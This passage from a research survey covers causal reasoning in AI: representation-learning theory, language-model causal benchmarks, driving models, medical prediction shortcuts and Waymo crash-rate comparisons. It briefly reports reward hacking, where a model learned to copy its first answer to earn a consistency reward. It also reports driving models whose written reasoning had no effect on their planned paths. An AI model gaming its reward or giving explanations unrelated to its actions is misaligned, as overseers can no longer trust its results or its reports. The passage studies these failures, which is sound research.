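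Interventions can help distinguish the true variables from the mixtures. If the light varies twice as much in a second environment, only one of the true variables changes, but both mixtures change and become correlated, with a coefficient of 0.6. A method that assumes each intervention affects only one variable can therefore reject the mixtures. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states that identifying hidden variables and their causal structure typically requires data from multiple interventions. It applies the same reasoning to features that researchers find inside trained networks, which can be easy to interpret even when other features also fit the evidence.

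Paired views are another source of information. If two photographs show the same car in different light, whatever their summaries have in common describes the car. According to the title of an earlier paper cited in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), training on augmented images "provably isolates content from style". Such training produces a block of numbers that describes the content, without a separate number for each causal variable.

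*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes two standards of success. Under the stricter standard, each learned number corresponds to one true variable, though the order and scale may differ. Under the weaker one, only groups of numbers correspond to groups of variables. An engineer could use the weaker result to ask what happens if the weather changes, but perhaps not to separate the effect of rain from that of light.

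Recent theory has reduced the amount of data required. For linear systems, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, with infinite data, having as many environments as hidden variables is enough to identify the variables and their graph up to a limited ambiguity. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, give guarantees for finite samples and need only a logarithmic number of interventions, each of which may affect several unknown variables. This is plausible because each intervention either changes a variable or doesn't, so ten interventions allow 1,024 patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 variables a different one.

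These theorems apply only to systems that meet their assumptions. Nobody can check them against the true variables behind real traffic scenes, and a change of city or season is unlikely to alter only a few hidden variables and leave every other mechanism unchanged.

### Large pretrained models

While this theory developed, much of the practical work moved to large pretrained models, especially CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions from the web. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) surveys the many methods that adapt CLIP to new domains. CLIP often does well on the standard benchmarks without training on them.

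This may be due more to the benchmarks than to CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how different the domains within each benchmark are from one another and found that they cluster closely together. It concludes that these tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the training data already contained similar images. Sketches in a benchmark are not a new environment for a network trained on millions of sketches. The paper proposes a harder test with larger visual changes and new classes.

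*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined how training data affect generalization by controlling which domains and classes they contained. Training on a greater variety of domains improved performance in new ones, but the networks still failed on some. Including a domain in training did not always improve performance on classes missing from that domain's training data. For example, a driving network trained on many images of snow and of cyclists separately might still miss a cyclist in snow.

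These findings fit the theory. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected ordinary training to succeed when the training environments cover those in use, and web-scale data cover far more environments than the handful in a DomainBed collection. Scale has therefore replaced the penalties as the sensible first choice for most image tasks. It works by leaving fewer situations outside the training data, so it gives little reason to trust a model on images from a sensor that nobody has used before, or on scans from a hospital whose records never reached the web. Shortcuts have remained a problem in medical models. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models were trained on more data, so they probably fail less often, but the extra data also make it harder for an outsider to find a test that the training data don't already cover.

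Good accuracy across many environments is also weaker evidence of causal knowledge than it might seem, because the theorem about robust agents assumed success after every local intervention on every variable, and no collection of photographs comes close to covering all of those interventions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more realistic tests. These would still be informative for large models, provided the developers could show that the test images were not in the training data.

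## Benchmark tests of causal reasoning in language and driving models

Researchers can ask a language model directly what would happen if someone took a certain action, but a correct answer is hard to interpret. The answer that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, may only repeat the model's training text. Designers of causal benchmarks therefore look for questions whose answers don't appear in any text.

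### Questions that recall cannot answer

One method replaces familiar variables with invented words. In the hospital example, "zorv" could mean severely ill, "plim" receive treatment and "glane" have a bad outcome. The question includes the arrows (being zorv affects plimming, and both affect glaning) and the probabilities from the earlier table. Medical knowledge no longer helps answer the question, but the calculations are the same.

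| Level | Question | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people who plim glane more often than people who don't? | Yes, 27.5% against 14% |
| Intervention | Would people glane more often if everyone plimmed than if nobody did? | No, 17.5% against 30% |
| Counterfactual | Would the people who plimmed have glaned less often if they had not plimmed? | No, 46% without plimming against 27.5% with it |

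The last answer uses the fact that 90% of the people who plim are zorv. Without plimming, their risk would have been 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. A computer can generate thousands of such questions by choosing graphs and probabilities at random and calculating the answers.

Jin and colleagues released CLadder, the best-known benchmark of this type, in 2023. In the same year, Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", arguing that training text states many causal facts, so a model can reproduce them without being able to infer any from data. Recent work such as *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) still cites their paper.

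*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo answers 55.5% of CLadder questions correctly, where guessing would get about half right. GPT-5.5 gets 94.7% overall and at least 88.6% on each of the ten question types. GPT-5.2 gets 91.7% overall but only 58.6% on one type.

CLadder's questions use newly generated numbers, so a model's scores cannot be explained by simple repetition of memorized answers. The model can still recall the adjustment formula, as a student would in an exam. The questions also supply the causal graph, which an analyst usually has to work out. A narrower form of the parrot argument therefore still holds, because a high score on CLadder is no evidence that a model can find the right causal graph for a new problem.

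### Programs with hidden values

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) built their questions from short programs, which they could rerun with a different input to get the correct answer. One program draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

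Suppose the program returned 23 for x = 20, and the model is asked what it would have returned for x = 10. Multiplying 20 by 5 or more gives at least 100, so the program must have added r to 20, and r was 3. With x = 10 it would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. This reasoning follows the same sequence of abduction, action and prediction as the example of the car stopping on ice. In the intervention version of the question, the researchers reveal that r is 3, and the model only has to run the program forwards.

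Many earlier "counterfactual" benchmarks leave out the step of inferring a hidden value. Vashishtha and colleagues give the example of adding 27 and 62 in base 9. The premise is unusual, but the answer (100) follows directly from do(base = 9), so the question is about an intervention.

The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B answered almost all of the intervention versions correctly. The table shows how often models gave exactly the right set of answers to the counterfactual versions, where several hidden values can fit the same output.

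| Model | Short branching programs | Long branching programs | While-loops | Three hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 28.2% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on worked solutions | 59.0% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 23.3% |
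| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement | 67.8% | 58.3% | 8.1% | 36.3% |

The counterfactual scores of o4-mini and QwQ-32B are below half only on the programs with three hidden values, though the paper describes them as below half without this qualification. Those programs require much more searching, because a model has to find every combination of three numbers that could have produced the output. Some of the gap between intervention and counterfactual scores therefore comes from the amount of calculation rather than the causal level.

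The word problems are a cleaner test because they need little searching. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the model must work out what eleven would have cost. Six discounted trays come to $350.88, so the remaining $3 means a fee of $0.50 per tray, and eleven trays would have cost $643.28 + $5.50 = $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the fee was stated and 68.6% when it was not. Having to infer the missing value causes difficulty even when the arithmetic is easy, at least for models of that generation.

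The last two rows of the table compare two ways of training a small model on short branching programs. Imitating a larger model's worked solutions greatly raised the score on similar programs but lowered it on while-loops. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised scores on all four types, though the score on while-loops stayed below 10%. Vashishtha and colleagues found that the model trained this way usually followed the right strategy, and that many of its remaining errors were calculation mistakes.

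### One passage, three questions

Most causal questions people ask do not come with a program or a table of probabilities. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 4,145 short passages, each with one five-option multiple-choice question at each of the three levels. Because all three questions share a passage, differences in subject or length cannot explain a difference in scores between levels.

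In their example, a patient has a blocked coronary artery, and his heart muscle deteriorates during the four hours before anyone treats him.

- Discovery: what caused the lack of blood to the heart? The passage states that the blockage did.
- Intervention: what would happen if doctors performed the standard procedure for reopening the artery? Blood flow would return.
- Counterfactual: would the damage have been smaller if doctors had detected the blockage at the first examination? Yes, because it developed while the artery remained blocked.

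| Respondent | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.50% | 81.92% | 73.05% |
| GPT-5 | 92.96% | 82.17% | 72.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.26% | 71.54% | 61.12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.03% | 53.47% | 43.26% |

People scored less than five points lower on the counterfactual questions than on the discovery questions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points lower. Giving Gemini a few solved examples raised its counterfactual score to 77.49%. The two Qwen models were equally good at finding a cause in the text, but the larger one, which is eight times the size of the smaller, did better on the other two tasks.

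The type of error also changed with the level. On discovery questions, Gemini 3 Flash's most common mistake was choosing a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. In half of its counterfactual errors, it chose a statement that the passage did not support. For example, an answer to the intervention question about the artery would be unsupported if it added that the procedure halves mortality, because the passage doesn't give that figure.

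### Reading, memory and supplied graphs

A model that gives such an answer may understand what the procedure does but fail to stick to the text. Li and colleagues found that marking the relevant sentences in the prompt raised accuracy by 3 points on discovery, 2.5 on intervention and 4.6 on counterfactuals. Better reading would therefore close part of the gap, though the improvements are small compared with Gemini's 18-point deficit on counterfactuals.

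The discovery questions are the closest to plain reading comprehension, because the passage contains the answer. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, also point out that "intervention" has a looser meaning in text benchmarks, where a model predicts the likely result of an action from a story, than in causal inference, where an intervention changes equations. They add that multiple-choice options can allow shortcuts, and that most passages come from news and Wikipedia, which are poor substitutes for medical records or legal files.

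A language model can take a shortcut on causal questions by picking the explanation that shares the most words or ideas with the event. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested 21 language models on pairs of statements and found that they tended to mistake similarity of meaning for causal explanation. None of the models, which are now more than a year old, scored above 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

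*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) proposes a better control, which keeps the evidence fixed and changes the causal question. Suppose a study shows that treated and untreated patients were alike before treatment. This supports the claim that the treatment caused the difference in their recovery, but it is irrelevant to whether the treatment would work in another country. A model gets credit only if it accepts the evidence for the first claim and rejects it for the second, so it cannot pass just by recognizing favourable evidence.

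Contamination is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues asked three strong models about each cause and effect without the passage, and kept only the pairs that none of them classified as inherently causal. This removes pairs that the models can link without reading the passage, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the public source texts may be in models' training data. Generated questions avoid this problem because their numbers are new, but their templates can still become familiar. For example, after the small Qwen model was trained on worked solutions, its score rose by 45 points on the familiar type of program and fell slightly on loops. CLadder has been public since 2023, so similar familiarity could explain some of the recent improvement on it.

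### Open questions and unfamiliar environments

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 questions without answer options, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. No single answer is correct, so the researchers scored each explanation in two ways and averaged the results. The first score is the share of causal links in the response that its own text supports. The second rates the response against criteria for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms.

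GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 56.33%. The most common fault in every model's weak responses was a missing or unsupported causal link. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in 14.5% of its weak responses, compared with 30% or more for the other five models.

A response could link its claims clearly and still be mistaken about the world, so these percentages do not mean that GPT-5.5 was wrong a third of the time. The main results include no answers written by people, so they do not show what a historian or an engineer would score. GPT-5.4, a language model from the same company as the winner, scored the responses. Its final scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, compared with 0.94 between human raters, so they are a reasonable guide to large differences but a weak basis for ranking models a few points apart.

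Other tests require models to act or analyse data. *CausalGame* (2026) places language-model agents in games with 14 settings. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4, but both scored only 32.0 in the setting where the environment shifts. With added noise, they scored 27.7 and 18.5 respectively. These low scores matter more for safety than the averages because a deployed system will encounter both noise and change.

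The newest models do better on some analytical tasks. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data-science agents, GPT-6 Astra ranks first in one comparison and GPT-5.5 ranks eleventh. In another comparison, GLM 5.3 ranks first and Astra fourth, so the ranking depends on the tasks. The published METER and *Executable Counterfactuals* scores are for older models, so they don't show the limits of Astra or other new models.

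### Checking consistency without an answer key

Labelled counterfactual questions take a lot of work to produce. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check that needs no labelled answers beyond a few worked examples that show the format. The model answers a question, changes one condition and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. In the catering problem, the model would change the number of trays from six to eleven and then back to six. The first and third answers should match, a property the researchers call double counterfactual consistency.

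The tests covered six fairly small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Repeating the procedure until the two answers matched took about four attempts on average. This improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition. It usually also improved accuracy on problems with irrelevant information, but Qwen models did worse on these when the prompt included examples. On altered programming questions, accuracy rose for the Llama models and fell for the Phi and Qwen models.

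The researchers also used consistency as a training reward, which gave slightly larger gains on the mathematics problems. But a model can earn this reward by copying its first answer into the third position. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model for too long, and they recommend stopping training early or hiding the first answer during the third step. A model can also be consistent without any causal understanding, since one that ignores both changes will give the same answer every time.

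### Compressed models

A model that runs in a car or on a phone often has to be smaller than the version researchers tested. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. *Compressed Causal Reasoning* (Nwaiwu, Jongsawat and Tungkasthan, 2025) compared a 16-bit version of Llama-3-8B with 8-bit and 4-bit versions on 3,000 CLadder questions, 1,000 for each level of causal reasoning. The 4-bit version's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point overall, and intervention questions were the most sensitive to quantization.

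This is mildly reassuring, but it covers one small model whose accuracy was already close to chance and so had little room to fall. The researchers also report that retrieving "causal facts" raised the 4-bit model's accuracy on interventions by 1.7 points. They made those facts from the benchmark's correct answers, so the gain is not evidence that retrieval improves causal reasoning.

### Driving models that explain themselves

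Some recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and produce both a written explanation and a planned path. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models understand what affects the car, and whether their paths change appropriately when the scene does.

They classify everything visible by its effect on the car. Suppose the car is crossing a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian beside the road and a parked car on the shoulder.

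- The green light is active, because removing it over the preceding two seconds would have changed the car's motion.
- The pedestrian is dormant. She has no effect now, but would have one if she stepped into the road within the next half-second.
- The parked car is a distractor, which is visible but has no plausible way to affect the car at this moment.

An intervention question is about what would change if the light turned red, while a counterfactual question is about whether a car that proceeded would still have done so if the light had been red.

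The scenes come from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a causal graph for each scene. People reviewed every draft and corrected 46% of them, most often because the model had listed a distractor as a cause. Chembu and colleagues note that imperfect prompts may have contributed to these errors. The finished benchmark has 7,285 questions, and an audit of 365 of them found three errors.

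For 1,000 questions, the researchers also computed a reference path that the car could safely take in the changed scene. For the original scenes, the reference is the path the car actually took. The path error is the average distance between the model's path and the reference.

| Model | Correct answers | Path error, original scene | Path error, intervention | Path error, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
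| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m | 4.91 m |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m | 2.97 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 1.96 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 1.57 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 1.70 m |
| Average of all 13 models | 52.5% | 3.70 m | 4.46 m | 3.09 m |

(The counterfactual paths cover two seconds and the others three, so their errors are not directly comparable.)

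Four of the 13 models scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Replies without a recognizable answer counted as wrong, so a very low score can reflect poor instruction-following as well as poor reasoning. Questions about associations were harder on average than those about interventions or counterfactuals, unlike in METER. Chembu and colleagues attribute this to one type of association question that exposed the models' bias towards particular answers.

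The models that answered the most questions correctly did not have the smallest path errors. Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation with path error in the original scenes (−0.1). In the changed scenes, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.3 for interventions and 0.7 for counterfactuals, so models that answered more questions correctly tended to have larger path errors. This is partly because three of the 13 are general models without specialized driving training.

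ImpromptuVLA answered 85% of intervention questions correctly, but its path error rose from 1.27 m in the original scenes to 5.69 m after an intervention. Some models kept almost the same path when the scene changed, while others swerved wildly or stopped. Only WiseAD adapted in proportion to the change, although it scored below chance on the questions.

These figures compare whole models, so they do not show how often a model answers that it would stop but then plans to continue. The reference paths are also computed, and a driver might reasonably choose a different one. A path that stops five metres earlier than the reference counts as an error of several metres but could be just as safe.

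Training for driving seems to make models' answers worse. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with general models built on the same language network, and the driving models scored 2.3 to 33.7 points lower. They attribute this to the design of the training rewards, and the losses were largest where the reward tied the model's reasoning to recorded paths. This explanation is plausible, but four pairs are too few to rule out other differences in training.

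In one scene, the researchers also replaced the models' written reasoning with texts that recommended contradictory manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, and OpenREAD's did not change as long as it had the camera images. At least in that scene, the written reasoning did not influence the path, so it would have misled an investigator who read it to find out why the car moved as it did.

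## Observation of systems in use: medical models and driverless cars

Hospital and road records cover conditions that no benchmark designer thought of, and they include real injuries and deaths. But the records also reflect how doctors and drivers reacted to what they saw, so even an accurate record can suggest the wrong action.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why neural networks, the most accurate models, were never used on patients.

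The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one data set, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. But a less accurate system, which was trained on the same kind of data and produced readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

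The pattern was true in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A causal graph of the case has two paths from asthma to death:

- asthma → death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous
- asthma → intensive care → death, because asthma prompts doctors to give care that prevents deaths

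Slides by Caruana (2017) mention another path, which is that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 25% of these asthma patients would die if sent home and 5% if sent to intensive care, and that doctors send 95% of them to intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, well below the 10.9% death rate among all patients in one of the project's real data sets. A model that predicts 6% is accurate, but the admission decision depends on the death rate if these patients are sent home, P(death | do(home), asthma), which is 25%. Sending them home removes the arrow from asthma to intensive care and leaves the harmful direct path from asthma to death.

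The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have retrained the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

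Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy here. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. A doctor can remove such a term or reverse its sign, but the records may contain too few asthma patients treated at home to show what the correct value is. A readable model helps only if somebody notices the problem, and a pattern that understates a risk is easier to miss than one that reverses it.

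### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Testing the pneumonia model at a second hospital would not have exposed the asthma problem if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care. Such testing is much better at exposing shortcuts that come from how researchers collected the data.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether the networks were really detecting disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model typical of dozens of studies, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of the resulting networks on thousands of X-rays.

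The networks became less accurate on images from new sources. The researchers then used methods that show which features of an image influence a network's output, and found that the networks relied on things like arrows on the image and the patient's position.

Many of the training collections made this almost inevitable, because all their COVID-19 images came from one source and all their other images came from elsewhere. An image's source therefore determined both its label and its style. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department at the University of Washington, that this "worst-case confounding" allows a system to recognize data sets without learning anything about disease.

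In the extreme case, a network that recognizes only the source correctly classifies every held-out image from the same collection. At a new hospital that photographs all its patients the same way, it does no better than guessing. Invariant training could not have removed this shortcut, because it needs environments that each contain both sick and healthy patients.

### Predictions that change the outcome

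If a hospital had followed the asthma rule, more asthma patients would have died than the model predicted, and routine monitoring could have revealed the error. Other harmful models appear to perform better after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre builds a model to predict survival from tumour growth, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best prognosis. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worse prognosis, respond better to radiotherapy.

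The following figures are invented. There are 100 patients in each group, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Predicted six-month survival | Survivors when everyone receives therapy | Survivors when the centre follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC here is the probability that a survivor had a better prediction than a patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model separates the two groups better because the centre has stopped treating the patients whom the therapy helped.

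A falling AUC can equally be good news. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen fewer people have heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor accuracy would no longer prevent those heart attacks.

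Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when each case occurs in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no patient characteristic. If treatment harms neither group, reserving it for patients with a good prognosis can't lower the AUC. This policy is harmful if everyone previously received an effective treatment, and beneficial if no one did. The AUC alone therefore doesn't show whether a model helped, but the AUC and the previous treatment policy together can.

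At the cancer centre, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with observed rates, would reveal a change. The usual response, however, is to update the model with the new data. It would then predict 20%, and the decision to withhold treatment would look even more reasonable. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if treatment decisions do not change, or change only where treatment has no effect. A model that changes patients' outcomes therefore loses its calibration, whether it helps or harms them.

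Withholding treatment can also stop doctors from discovering that a prediction has become wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10% do not receive treatment with a machine that oxygenates the blood. If the technology improves so that these patients could benefit, nobody finds out, because none of them receives it.

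Coma is the clearest example. If doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients because a test predicts no recovery, all 100 die and the test appears perfect. Anywhere from 0 to 100 of them might have recovered if they had stayed on life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects what doctors can learn from their records.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

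### The number of miles needed to show safety

Passengers and other road users also need to know whether a system reduces harm. This is hard to measure for driverless cars, mainly because fatal crashes are rare. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than this.

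If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p.

With p = 1.09 / 100,000,000, this gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

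A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety this way before selling cars to the public.

Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the first of these distances. But the formula assumes that no one died in those miles and that the risk per mile stayed constant, even though developers change their software. The figure of 1.09 also covers all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles, so it is the wrong benchmark for cars on city streets.

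A contributor to a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds a driverless car without precautions, so the contributor and colleagues calculate how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. This can reduce the distance needed, but the conclusion then depends on how good the earlier evidence was.

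### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare directly. Waymo publishes its own comparison, using crashes that American regulators require it to report and methods from its peer-reviewed papers. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
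| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The percentages imply three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. The same calculation for crashes with any injury gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Neither range includes uncertainty in the benchmark.

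The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did a separate analysis of data from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Given the chance variation in a count of 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. The agreement is encouraging, although both analyses depend on Waymo's mileage and its descriptions of crashes.

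Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, they were 86% and 90% lower. Waymo says the insurer Swiss Re made this comparison in collaboration with Waymo.

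### The causal assumptions behind each adjustment

These comparisons are meant to show how many crashes there would have been if people had driven the same miles, which is a question about an intervention. Those drives never happened, so each adjustment to the human benchmark depends on an assumption.

**Place.** Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, according to Waymo's benchmarks. Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there, as the adjustment formula requires:

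human rate on Waymo's miles = Σ human rate in area × share of Waymo's miles in that area.

Applying this to its five cities gives the 3.77 in the table. The assumption is that people driving Waymo's routes would have crashed at the average rate for the area.

The overall IIHS figure appears to use different weights, based on human mileage in each city. Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 human crashes over about 222 billion miles, which gives the overall human rate of 4.06 per million miles. The results for each city are therefore more informative. Waymo's rate was below the human one by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had 4% more crashes per mile than human drivers, but its cars had covered only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall rate, human drivers would have about two reportable crashes in that distance.

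**Road type and weather.** Both analyses leave out freeways. Waymo's cities also have little snow, so the results do not show how its cars would compare with human drivers on snowy roads. Reweighting cannot supply crash rates for conditions in which the cars have not driven.

People crash more often late at night. Waymo does not adjust for this because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. If its cars drive more at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the true reduction in crashes is larger than estimated. The opposite is true if they drive less at night.

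Waymo must report very minor collisions, and 41% of its reported crashes changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. People often do not report such collisions to the police, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may be wrong for particular cities. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

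Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the weak 35% result in San Francisco could also reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. By Waymo's count, injury crashes in the city were 90% less frequent.

**Passengers.** Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of crashes involving driverless cars happened with no passenger on board to injure. In the paper's comparison of crash severity, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars reduce injuries even if the software drives no better, so whether to adjust for them depends on whether the question is about injuries or driving ability.

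A single missing factor could explain the whole difference in injury crashes only if it made the benchmark 5.6 times too high. Several smaller errors in the same direction could still mean that the true reduction is considerably smaller than 82%.

### Objections to the human benchmark

Streetsblog USA objects in its title that human drivers set too low a standard. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different interventions. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to compare them with the average driver, provided that they replace average driving, while a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one needs a stricter comparison.

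*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion with the writer of the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, makes the broader criticism that some comparisons use mismatched baselines. For example, they count only crashes that were mostly the car's fault, or compare driving in easy conditions with averages that include hard ones. A good overall rate can also hide negligent behaviour or a transfer of risk from one group to another.

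Waymo's comparison avoids the fault problem and partly addresses the transfer of risk by reporting results for each type of crash. Injury crashes were 93% less frequent for pedestrians and 86% less frequent for cyclists, while rear-end crashes were only 48% less frequent. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. If a robotaxi made two other cars swerve into each other, the crash would not appear in Waymo's crash rate.

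A cautious car could also transfer risk to others by braking suddenly. According to *Rise of the machines* (2026), the paper behind the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Any effect of sudden braking was therefore too small to make Waymo's cars more likely than human drivers to be hit from behind, but it could still explain why the second reduction was smaller.

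### Crash types without mileage

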